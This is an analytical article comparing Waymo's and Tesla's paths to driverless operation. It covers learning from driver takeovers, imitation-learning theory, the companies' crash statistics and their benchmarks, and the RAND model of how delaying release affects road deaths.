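In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a way round this. They used 11,162 takeovers from supervised production cars in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing to retrain the cars' driving model. They tested each version in a simulator on 587 difficult scenes rebuilt from real recordings.

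| Training | Scenes passed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model already in the cars | 70.9% |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.3% |
| Copying corrected versions of the recorded driving | 81.6% |

To correct a recording, the researchers moved the driver's manoeuvre 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They also generated variations on the software's own plan, in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A second network scored all these paths, and the best one replaced the recorded path if it scored clearly higher.

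Plain copying reduced the model's failures by about 15%, and the corrected version reduced them by about 37%. The gains on real roads may differ, because the simulated traffic repeated its recorded movements and could not react to the car. Tesla's fleet would produce 11,162 critical interventions in about three hours at the rate estimated earlier for its customers. Tesla is therefore more likely to lack good ways to interpret takeovers than to lack takeovers.

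### What supervision hides

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done next. The best measurement of how much this matters is in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's safety drivers supervised around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020.

Waymo's cars touched another vehicle, a person or an object 20 times. Its engineers then used the same version of the software to simulate what would have happened without each human takeover.

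In 27 cases the simulation ended in a collision that the safety driver had prevented. Waymo also counted two real collisions as simulated because they would have been more severe without the takeover, giving 29 simulated collisions and 18 actual ones. Anyone counting only real collisions would have missed 27 of the 47.

Supervision also changed which kinds of collision appeared in the record. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 really happened, all with another vehicle running into the Waymo, but only one of the 15 collisions with crossing or turning vehicles did. A safety driver can do little about a car approaching from behind, but can brake for one that pulls out ahead. Engineers relying only on the real collisions would have concluded that their software had almost no trouble at junctions.

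The simulated count is uncertain because Waymo's model of other road users gave one fixed response to each situation, while a real driver might have reacted differently, for example because they were looking at a phone. Waymo also found that more than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to any contact. Since 27 collisions were prevented, this implies more than 27,000 takeovers, so the number of takeovers is a poor guide to the number of crashes avoided.

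Tesla can run the same kind of simulation, but its customers have less training than Waymo's safety drivers and probably react less consistently. That makes it harder to tell whether a driver's intervention prevented a crash or the driver was just nervous.

### How errors compound

There is also a theoretical reason why learning from good human driving may not be enough. The best-known result in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert, comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

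Let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive. Let *ε* be the chance that the system makes a wrong decision in the kind of situation that the expert's driving leads to. If the system always stayed in such situations, it would make about *εT* mistakes. But one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway across a lane line. It has no examples of that, so in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong. A first mistake at step *t* can then cost about *T* − *t* more. Adding this up over all the steps gives

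*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *εT*²/2

so the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Ross and colleagues state the limit as *T*²*ε*.

Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the system drive while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The system trains on all the labels so far, then drives again and gets new ones. If its error rate is *ε* in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong decision can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

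Suppose *ε* is one in 100,000, *T* is 1,000 and *u* is 5. The limit is 10 errors for a system that has only copied the expert, and 0.05 for one that the expert has corrected in situations the system itself got into. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first limit and doubles the second. The improvement depends on the system being able to recover from its mistakes. A car that has taken a corner too wide can steer back, so *u* is small, but if it hits somebody, no later decision can undo the harm.

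Customer interventions fall between these two cases. They resemble DAgger because the software, not a human expert, got the car into the situation. But DAgger's expert labels every situation, while a customer corrects only some. A customer who does nothing may approve of the car's driving or may not be paying attention.

*HG-DAgger* (2018) is closer to what happens in a Tesla, because the expert decides when to take over. In its tests, training was more stable and behaviour more human-like than with DAgger or plain copying. That supports learning from takeovers in principle, but an expert recruited for an experiment is a better teacher than a tired commuter. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's guarantees depend on several assumptions and do not ensure good performance from a finite amount of data.

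Customers also take over early in a mistake, so the recording doesn't show the rest of the software's attempt to recover. Tesla therefore gets many examples of how to correct a mistake as it starts, but very few of what to do several seconds later, and a driverless car needs to handle both. Waymo's driverless fleet records those later situations, and its engineers can label them afterwards with what the car should have done, which is closer to DAgger. Tesla has been able to do the same since it removed its monitors.

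Later work makes squared growth look less inevitable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the errors of a system that only copies demonstrations can also grow in proportion to *T*, if it trains with a penalty based on how much probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. The proof assumes that the system can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same rule at every step. It also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, which human drivers do not. For experts who vary, they found that squared growth is unavoidable in general, though the system can avoid it under a condition similar to recoverability.

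A simulator can help as well. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, traced much of the problem to systems that rely on their own previous actions. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a network can predict the next action well by repeating the last one. On the road, such a network may stop and never set off again. They showed that, for a broad class of such problems, practice in a simulator can correct the fault without further help from the expert. The theory therefore favours learning from the system's own mistakes, but some of those mistakes can happen in simulation, which both Waymo and Tesla use.

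### Waymo's "false summit"

In August 2026 Waymo argued that improving a driver-assistance system until it becomes fully autonomous is a "false summit", meaning that developers who try it will think they are nearly finished when the hardest part is still ahead. It reasoned that human supervisors handle unusual situations without noticing, so only driverless cars reveal them.

The San Francisco power failure supports this. In a supervised fleet, each driver would have taken over and driven on, and the developer might never have learned that a whole fleet could get stuck at once.

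The flooding fault, however, favors the supervised route, because it lasted four years and more than 200 million driverless miles before Waymo's recall. A fleet driving a billion supervised miles a month would have met many more flooded roads, and every driver who braked before the water would have given the engineers a warning. Supervised fleets are better at finding rare hazards, though engineers can learn more from driverless fleets about what happens when nobody intervenes.

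Waymo learned mainly from supervised miles in its first decade, and it now has a commercial reason to downplay those miles. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that the company wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing.

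Tesla has since weakened the strongest version of the claim, that driver assistance cannot lead to driverless operation. Its driverless total grew from the 380,000 miles that Fox Business reported in July to probably close to 10 million by December, in cars whose software developed from a driver-assistance product. Judging whether this route can be as safe as aiming directly for full autonomy requires the crash records.

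A more modest version of the claim still holds. Tesla reached driverless service by running its own fleet in a few cities rather than by improving its customers' software until they could stop watching the road. Much as Waymo had done, it ran the fleet first with monitors and then without them.

### Ten billion miles and the returns to data

Musk had expected Tesla's cars to be able to drive unsupervised once they had accumulated enough miles, first putting the threshold at 6 billion and then at 10 billion. Tesla's customers reached 10 billion within months of his naming that figure, but still had to supervise their cars. At the rate they were driving in late April, the total would have passed 16 billion by December.

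The target of 10 billion miles was close to the 11 billion that Kalra and Paddock estimated would be needed to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, but supervised miles cannot count towards that figure. The target is arbitrary as a measure of training data, because some miles are far more useful for training than others.

Waymo has published some evidence on how much additional data helps. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes to predict how road users would move and to plan a car's path. Prediction errors fell with more computing power, roughly following a power law, as they do for language models. The best use of ten times the computing power was to make the model about four times as large and train it on nearly three times as much data.

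The models also drove a simulated car. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Larger models failed less often, which matters because copying human drivers better does not always produce better driving. Compounding errors evidently did not stop the models from improving as they grew, at least in 30-second scenes.

Some of the study's findings support Tesla's approach. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. The researchers suspect that driving models need more data because most driving is uneventful, so it takes a lot of driving to capture unusual events. A small model can also run quickly on a car's computer, so a developer with plenty of data can use the improved model directly in its vehicles.

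Yet the study used only 5.6 million miles, all driven manually by Waymo's safety drivers. By April 2026, Tesla's customers were covering that distance in less than five hours. A power law also means diminishing returns. If errors fell with the square root of mileage, for example, 50 times the data would reduce them only about sevenfold. The curve also flattened at the largest scales, though the researchers thought the limited data might explain this.

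A smaller experiment suggested that a company can also learn from cars it doesn't own. The researchers trained models on the movements of surrounding traffic but not those of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of watching other road users taught the models as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. A Waymo in busy traffic can watch many vehicles at once, so the company has access to much more human driving than its own mileage suggests. All the recordings came from Waymo's sensors, however, and cheaper ones might not track other vehicles as well.

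### The best case for Tesla

Tesla may have started slowly because it was solving a broader problem. Waymo first needed software that worked in part of one city, while Tesla's had to cope with almost any road in North America. If a system has learned to drive in general, adding a city should take little more than cars, depots and permission. In August, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* summarised the view of Tesla's supporters that the company was close to this point and would then quickly overtake Waymo. Electrek saw no clear evidence for this view at the time.

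Tesla expanded driverless rides from one city to six in about six months, while more than three years passed between Waymo's public launches in Phoenix and San Francisco. In Austin, Tesla's service area grew from about 272 square miles earlier in 2026 to 443 in November and 689 in December, according to IT之家. Tesla's cameras are cheap enough to put in every car it sells, so the fleet that gathers data grows with ordinary sales. Asplund puts that fleet at about 7 million cars.

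Some of this growth reflects Tesla's manufacturing capacity more than its software. Tesla builds its own robotaxis, and by December more than 1,000 Cybercabs were on the Texas register. A company with a factory can expand quickly once its software is good enough for a few cities, even if that software would fail in many others. IT之家 also reported that enthusiasts could not get rides in some parts of the enlarged Austin area. Waymo has been expanding quickly too.

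A better test would be how Tesla's cars perform in a city where the company has not first run a supervised taxi fleet, especially a city with snow or unfamiliar road layouts. Texas and Florida provide only part of that test.

### What prevents a clean verdict

Comparing Waymo and Tesla can't isolate the effect of selling early because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, which probably made its early driverless service easier to achieve but slowed its expansion. Tesla relies on cameras, and the difference in sensors might explain why Waymo removed its safety drivers years before Tesla removed its monitors.

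Their operating domains differ as well. A mile in central San Francisco is harder than one on a wide suburban road, so mileage alone doesn't show how much each company learned. Waymo also had a great deal of money. Asplund puts its total funding at more than $27 billion, while Tesla's spending on autonomy is hard to separate from the rest of its budget.

Better AI methods may matter more than any of these. Waymo began before modern deep learning and built separate programs for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. It later replaced many of them with a few large models. Tesla released the neural network in its version 12 series to customers less than two years before its first rides without monitors. XPeng started later still and got permission for its citywide trial in only eleven months. Some of Tesla's recent speed may therefore come from removing its supervisors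 in 2026 instead of 2020, regardless of its route.

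## Crash records of supervised and driverless fleets

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Tesla's customers have about half as many serious crashes with FSD as when driving Teslas themselves on similar roads, although part of that gap may reflect when they choose to switch it on. In their first months, Tesla's robotaxis appear to have crashed more often than human drivers, and their driverless record is still too short for a firm comparison with Waymo's. Crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged have killed more people in total than crashes involving Waymo's cars, but over a far greater distance.

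### What companies have to report

Most of the public evidence comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, a 2021 rule that makes companies report crashes involving automation, with different thresholds for different systems. A carmaker must report a crash involving driver assistance if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and somebody was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Until June 2025, operators of Level 4 cars also had to report almost any physical contact, and one reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

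On 16 June 2025 NHTSA set minimum damage thresholds for Level 4 reports, much closer to those for reporting a crash to the police. Raw counts from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same company.

Human drivers report much less than fleet operators do. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, partly because drivers want to keep their insurance premiums down. Comparing reported crashes therefore makes a company that reports every scratched bumper look worse relative to human drivers than it is.

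### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, dealt with this mismatch by reading the reports one at a time. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had too little detail to judge, which left 736 incidents.

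For each of these incidents, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both, which was less favourable to the driverless cars. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

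Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles in the period. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, according to police records. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The researchers left out motorways, where Waymo was not yet driverless.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
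|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so it is hardly evidence either way.

The gap was wider for crashes with injuries, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49, or 81% fewer. Some of that gap is unrelated to driving skill, because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and had no occupants who could be hurt. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo had passengers.

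Waymo's cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended other cars. This counts against the worry that robotaxis cause crashes by braking oddly, but the evidence is weaker because the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

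The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to judge what a reasonable person would do. They checked their judgement against the reports, some of which mention the police. The police were involved in 16% of the incidents marked "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses", so the sorting was sensible and probably counted too many crashes against the companies. Another weakness is that the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

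The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on average, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The result applies only to Waymo. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the same criteria, but the researchers lacked the mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

No Waymo crash in the study killed anyone, but this is weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers in the comparison were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 50 million miles would average 1.1 fatal crashes and have about a one-in-three chance of none.

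### Waymo's figures for 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its own comparison covering the 271.3 million driverless miles it had recorded by the end of June 2026. Waymo counts only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which avoids the problem of minor scrapes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
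| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last line matters most but is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The count could be three by luck even if the underlying average were as high as nine, but nine would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

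The size of these reductions depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, since a taxi fleet spends its time on busy streets, but together with the estimates' different boundaries they make Waymo's benchmark about five times as high.

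The IIHS researchers found a much lower human rate across their four cities, 1.49, but Waymo's 0.67 is still 55% below it, even though Waymo's figure includes injuries too slight for most people to report. The true reduction could therefore be well short of 82%, but only a very large error would eliminate it. Waymo's Austin record has also improved since those two early crashes, with an injury rate 84% below the benchmark after 21 million miles there.

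In a post on 24 September, Waymo said its 841 fewer injury crashes meant that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming each crash would have hurt at least one person. This treats the benchmark as exact. It also credits Waymo for the miles its cars drove empty, which Hubbard reported were 47.9% of its California mileage in the third quarter. If that share held everywhere, and all of Waymo's injury crashes were counted against only the miles with a rider on board, the rate would rise to about 1.3 per million miles, still about two-thirds below the benchmark.

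Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, or nearly half. At the human rate, it would have had 169. The reduction was larger at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 at the human rate. If other drivers were at fault in most of the rear-end collisions, as in the IIHS sample, better software can prevent only some of Waymo's remaining crashes.

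Waymo's total crashes keep rising because its fleet is growing. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while the rate per mile fell, and that most were minor. A city council that looks only at the count could wrongly conclude that the cars are getting worse.

### How Tesla counts collisions

Tesla also classes a crash as serious, or a "major collision", if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A "minor collision" sets off no such restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 0.15 seconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

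Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the November 2025 figures as 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. By February 2026, the average distance between major collisions had risen to 5.3 million miles, according to EV Insider (2026). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists Tesla's three baselines from the same month.

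| Baseline | Miles per major collision | How many times further FSD goes |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

Teslas driven by a person without FSD, but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, already go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the American average. The eightfold figure for FSD therefore mostly reflects the benefit of driving a modern Tesla, and FSD itself might explain the remaining factor of 2.4.

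Even the factor of 3.3 is too high, because Tesla's national average counts a different kind of crash. Tesla says it divided national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing. Many such crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, and the federal data Tesla used already recorded whether one had deployed. A May 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), reported a comparison by Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, that counted only airbag crashes on both sides. He found that an earlier claim of ten times the distance between crashes shrank to about three times.

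Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer than a human driver, because the comparison has other problems. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Most FSD driving is on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, had already dismissed the November report as "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

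Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it defends the method in its published explanation. It chose the towing database as the closest federal match for severity, and it notes that unreported crashes could make human drivers look safer than they are. Tesla is right that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct one, and that comparison deserves more attention than the eightfold figure the company advertises.

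### FSD against manual driving on the same kinds of road

The most useful data come from Tesla's *Article 39*, evidence prepared for European regulators. It breaks down major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 by type of road. In the table, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and arterials are main roads for through traffic. All the manually driven cars have active safety features.

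| Road | FSD share of miles | Manual share of miles | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterials | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collectors | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, a raw rate 2.5 times lower than that of manual driving. Multiplying the manual rate on each type of road by the distance FSD covered there removes the effect of FSD's extra motorway driving. Drivers without FSD would have had about 257 major collisions on motorways, 92 on arterials, 321 on urban collectors and 82 on local streets, or roughly 752 in all. FSD had about half as many, so the factor falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

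Tesla acknowledges the most serious remaining problem, which is that its data do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the drive was. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain or before an awkward junction, the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla also limited the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer, but describes no such limit for the manually driven group, which probably includes older cars.

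The five-second rule may also favor FSD. If the software gets into trouble and the driver takes control six seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 220 feet in five seconds and a quarter of a mile in the 30 seconds used by the federal rule. The longer window would also include crashes that had nothing to do with the system, so a fair count lies somewhere between the totals under the two rules.

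One trend in the data favours Tesla. On urban collectors, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. Careful choice of when to use FSD is unlikely to explain its whole advantage, because drivers would have had to become much choosier in a single year, and they did a larger share of their FSD driving on those streets than before. On motorways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, a change small enough to be chance.

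On this evidence, a driver with FSD probably has fewer serious crashes than the same driver without it, though the reduction may be less than half. Tesla has the data to narrow the uncertainty by comparing the same owners on the same routes with the system on and off, but it keeps the underlying crash records secret.

### The European figures

Tesla has used similar statistics to seek approval in Europe. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of the data Tesla showed officials in Sweden and the Netherlands. Researchers called the data misleading.

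The *Article 39* evidence also includes test driving by Tesla's engineers in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles. Manually driven Teslas in North America average only about 0.4 major collisions over that distance. A clean record was therefore likely whether or not the software was good, especially with trained engineers supervising it.

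Customers' driving has since provided better evidence. EVWire (2026) reports Tesla's results for 10 April to 26 July 2026 in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. On motorways, FSD had no collisions in 26.0 million miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have been expected to have between eight and nine collisions, and the chance of it having none would be about one in 5,000. The two rates therefore do differ, but the reason could still be when drivers chose to use FSD.

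FSD had six collisions off the motorways. According to zecar, Tesla claims that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions overall than manual driving over 65 million kilometres. With only six collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 2.4 to 14.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Early data suggest that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than its customers do. Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in federal data by February 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles around Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's safety reports give a typical interval of 229,000 miles between minor collisions, which would mean the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. The robotaxis' crash rate was about eight times the rate drawn from NHTSA's figures, which is one crash every 500,000 miles.

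Both multiples probably overstate the problem, because robotaxi reports can include very gentle contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Tesla's definition of a minor collision would leave all of these out.

A comparison with Waymo has the same problem. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million miles. If a reasonable person would have reported all of them to the police, Tesla's rate was about 14 times the 1.28 that IIHS researchers found for Waymo. If only 22% met that standard, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's rate was about three times Waymo's. The right share is probably above 22%, because Tesla opened its service six days after the new reporting thresholds took effect and so never reported under the old ones. Tesla's early robotaxis therefore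 probably crashed more often than Waymo's, even though nearly all of them carried a safety monitor who could stop the car.

Those 14 crashes provide little information about the cars without monitors, because Tesla had only just begun driverless rides by then. The Cybercab's eight crashes by mid-November are little more useful, because a crash rate cannot be calculated without the Cybercab's own mileage.

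Even with complete and accurate crash records, the nearly 2 million driverless miles that Tesla had by the end of September would be a small sample. Over that distance, human drivers in the IIHS cities would have about eight police-reportable crashes, and Waymo would have two or three. Eight or ten crashes would suggest that Tesla was no better than human drivers. One or five would not show whether it was better or worse than Waymo, because either number could be due to chance. Crashes with a serious injury or death are even rarer. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, about two would occur in 10 million miles, which is probably close to Tesla's driverless total by early December. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of having none over that distance.

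Severity would also have to be judged in the same way for both companies. The IIHS researchers judged it by reading Waymo's descriptions of its crashes, and they warned that this method will not be able to handle larger fleets. They want NHTSA to collect mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless from supervised operation. Two senators also complained of gaps in NHTSA's data in their letter to the agency, which Senator Markey's office published.

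### Why the two fleets' rates cannot be divided

Tesla customers using FSD had 0.20 major collisions per million miles in 2025. Airbags have deployed in Waymo vehicles about 0.05 times per million miles. Because the two rates measure different events, their ratio doesn't show that Waymo is four times safer.

A supervised fleet's crash rate depends on its drivers as well as its software, so it can't be compared directly with a driverless fleet's. Suppose one company's software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its customers catch all but one in a thousand. That fleet crashes once every 10 million miles. A second company's software makes such a mistake only once every million miles, but with no driver to catch it, each mistake causes a crash. The second fleet therefore crashes ten times as often, even though its software makes dangerous mistakes one-hundredth as often.

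Tesla's drivers could plausibly be making a difference on this scale. At the rate volunteers logged in mid-2025, Tesla's drivers made nearly 15,000 critical interventions for every major collision. Most of these interventions were probably unnecessary, but if one in a thousand prevented a major collision, the software alone would have had about 16 times as many major collisions as the supervised fleet did.

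The roads also differ. FSD drives 63% of its miles on motorways across North America, while Waymo drives mainly on city streets, often with no one in the car. Tesla also counts crashes that trigger restraints other than airbags, such as the devices that tighten seat belts.

The companies' crash records are more informative when Tesla's is compared with that of people driving the same kind of car themselves, and Waymo's with that of human drivers on the same streets.

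Waymo's 82% reduction and Tesla's 50% should not be ranked against each other because they use different benchmarks. Tesla's figure compares its cars with modern cars that have automatic emergency braking. Waymo's benchmark includes older cars without it, so the objection about vehicle age applies to Waymo too. If driving newer cars would halve the human injury rate, that rate would fall from 5.6 times Waymo's to 2.8 times.

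### Deaths, and who was at fault

Tesla's driver assistance has been involved in far more harm in total. Lambert counts nearly 4,000 Tesla reports under the federal rule, about 85% of the driver-assistance total, and notes that Teslas probably drive more miles with such systems than any other make.

There is no reliable total for deaths. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse appeared to play a part. The investigation covered crashes only up to 2023, and more have come to light since. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported the latest three in November.

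Waymo does not count deaths separately, but its figures suggest that about three of its crashes by June 2026 caused a serious injury or worse, so at most about three were fatal, excluding any for which it had not obtained a police report. Other road users started the two best-known fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a stopped Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled.

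These cases show that a car can be involved in a fatal crash without causing it. In the IIHS sample, the researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 driverless crashes. They judged that it was the main contributor in five and may have been in another five.

Nobody can produce the same breakdown for Tesla, because the company redacts the crash description in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. Lambert has been identifying fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city, the time and the car's speed, with local news reports. This method can establish that a system was on during a fatal crash, but it seldom reveals what the system did.

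*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The software may have braked for something that was not there. But Tesla also designs FSD to slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings, so the same thing could have happened if a driver had fallen ill. Tesla redacted the part of the reports that explains why the cars stopped.

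The driver and the manufacturer can also share responsibility for a crash. In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash in Florida in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla has appealed. Such disputes are hard to avoid with a supervised product, because the software and the driver both have a chance to prevent a crash.

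The larger number of deaths does not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous than ordinary driving. By the spring of 2026, Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with FSD and many more with Autopilot. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 109 deaths in 10 billion miles. That benchmark is too generous for newer cars driven mostly on motorways. A fair one would be the death rate for similar Teslas driven manually on the same roads, but it can't be calculated from Tesla's collision tables, which group fatal crashes with all others that set off an airbag.

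## Whether waiting for full autonomy costs lives

The moral case for early release is that people are dying in crashes the system could prevent, so a longer delay means more deaths. The argument works for a driverless car known to be safer than human drivers, unless releasing it early slows the development of later versions. It is weaker for systems that a human must supervise and for cars whose safety nobody has measured yet.

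### Musk's argument and the doctors' version

In his 2016 master plan, Musk defended selling Autopilot, which some critics wanted Tesla to switch off. He wrote that the system was already significantly safer than a person driving without it, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or of legal liability.

Musk added the condition "when used correctly", which leaves out drivers who stop watching the road. A count of lives saved has to include those drivers and the fatal crashes that NHTSA later linked to misuse. He condemned only self-interested delay, so his objection doesn't apply to a developer that holds back because it doubts its system is safe.

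His evidence was also weak. He cited one American road death per 89 million miles and said that Autopilot would soon have driven twice that distance. Human drivers would average two deaths over that distance and have about a one-in-seven chance of none, so even a record of no deaths would have been little evidence that Autopilot was safer.

Doctors made a more careful version of the argument in May 2026. Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths* asks states to allow driverless cars "where the data supports it" and asks Congress to make every operator publish its crashes and mileage. The founding signatories relied on Waymo's record, and Waymo employees wrote the main study they cited, as Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) pointed out.

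### The RAND model

The best-known estimate of how delay affects road deaths comes from *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), which describes a model that calculates yearly deaths with and without autonomous cars. The user supplies assumptions about how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly autonomous cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them, because the model doesn't predict these things.

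Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tried 500 combinations of assumptions, and RAND published two of the resulting scenarios as an illustration.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
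| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 520,000 more lives here, even though buyers take up the late cars faster.

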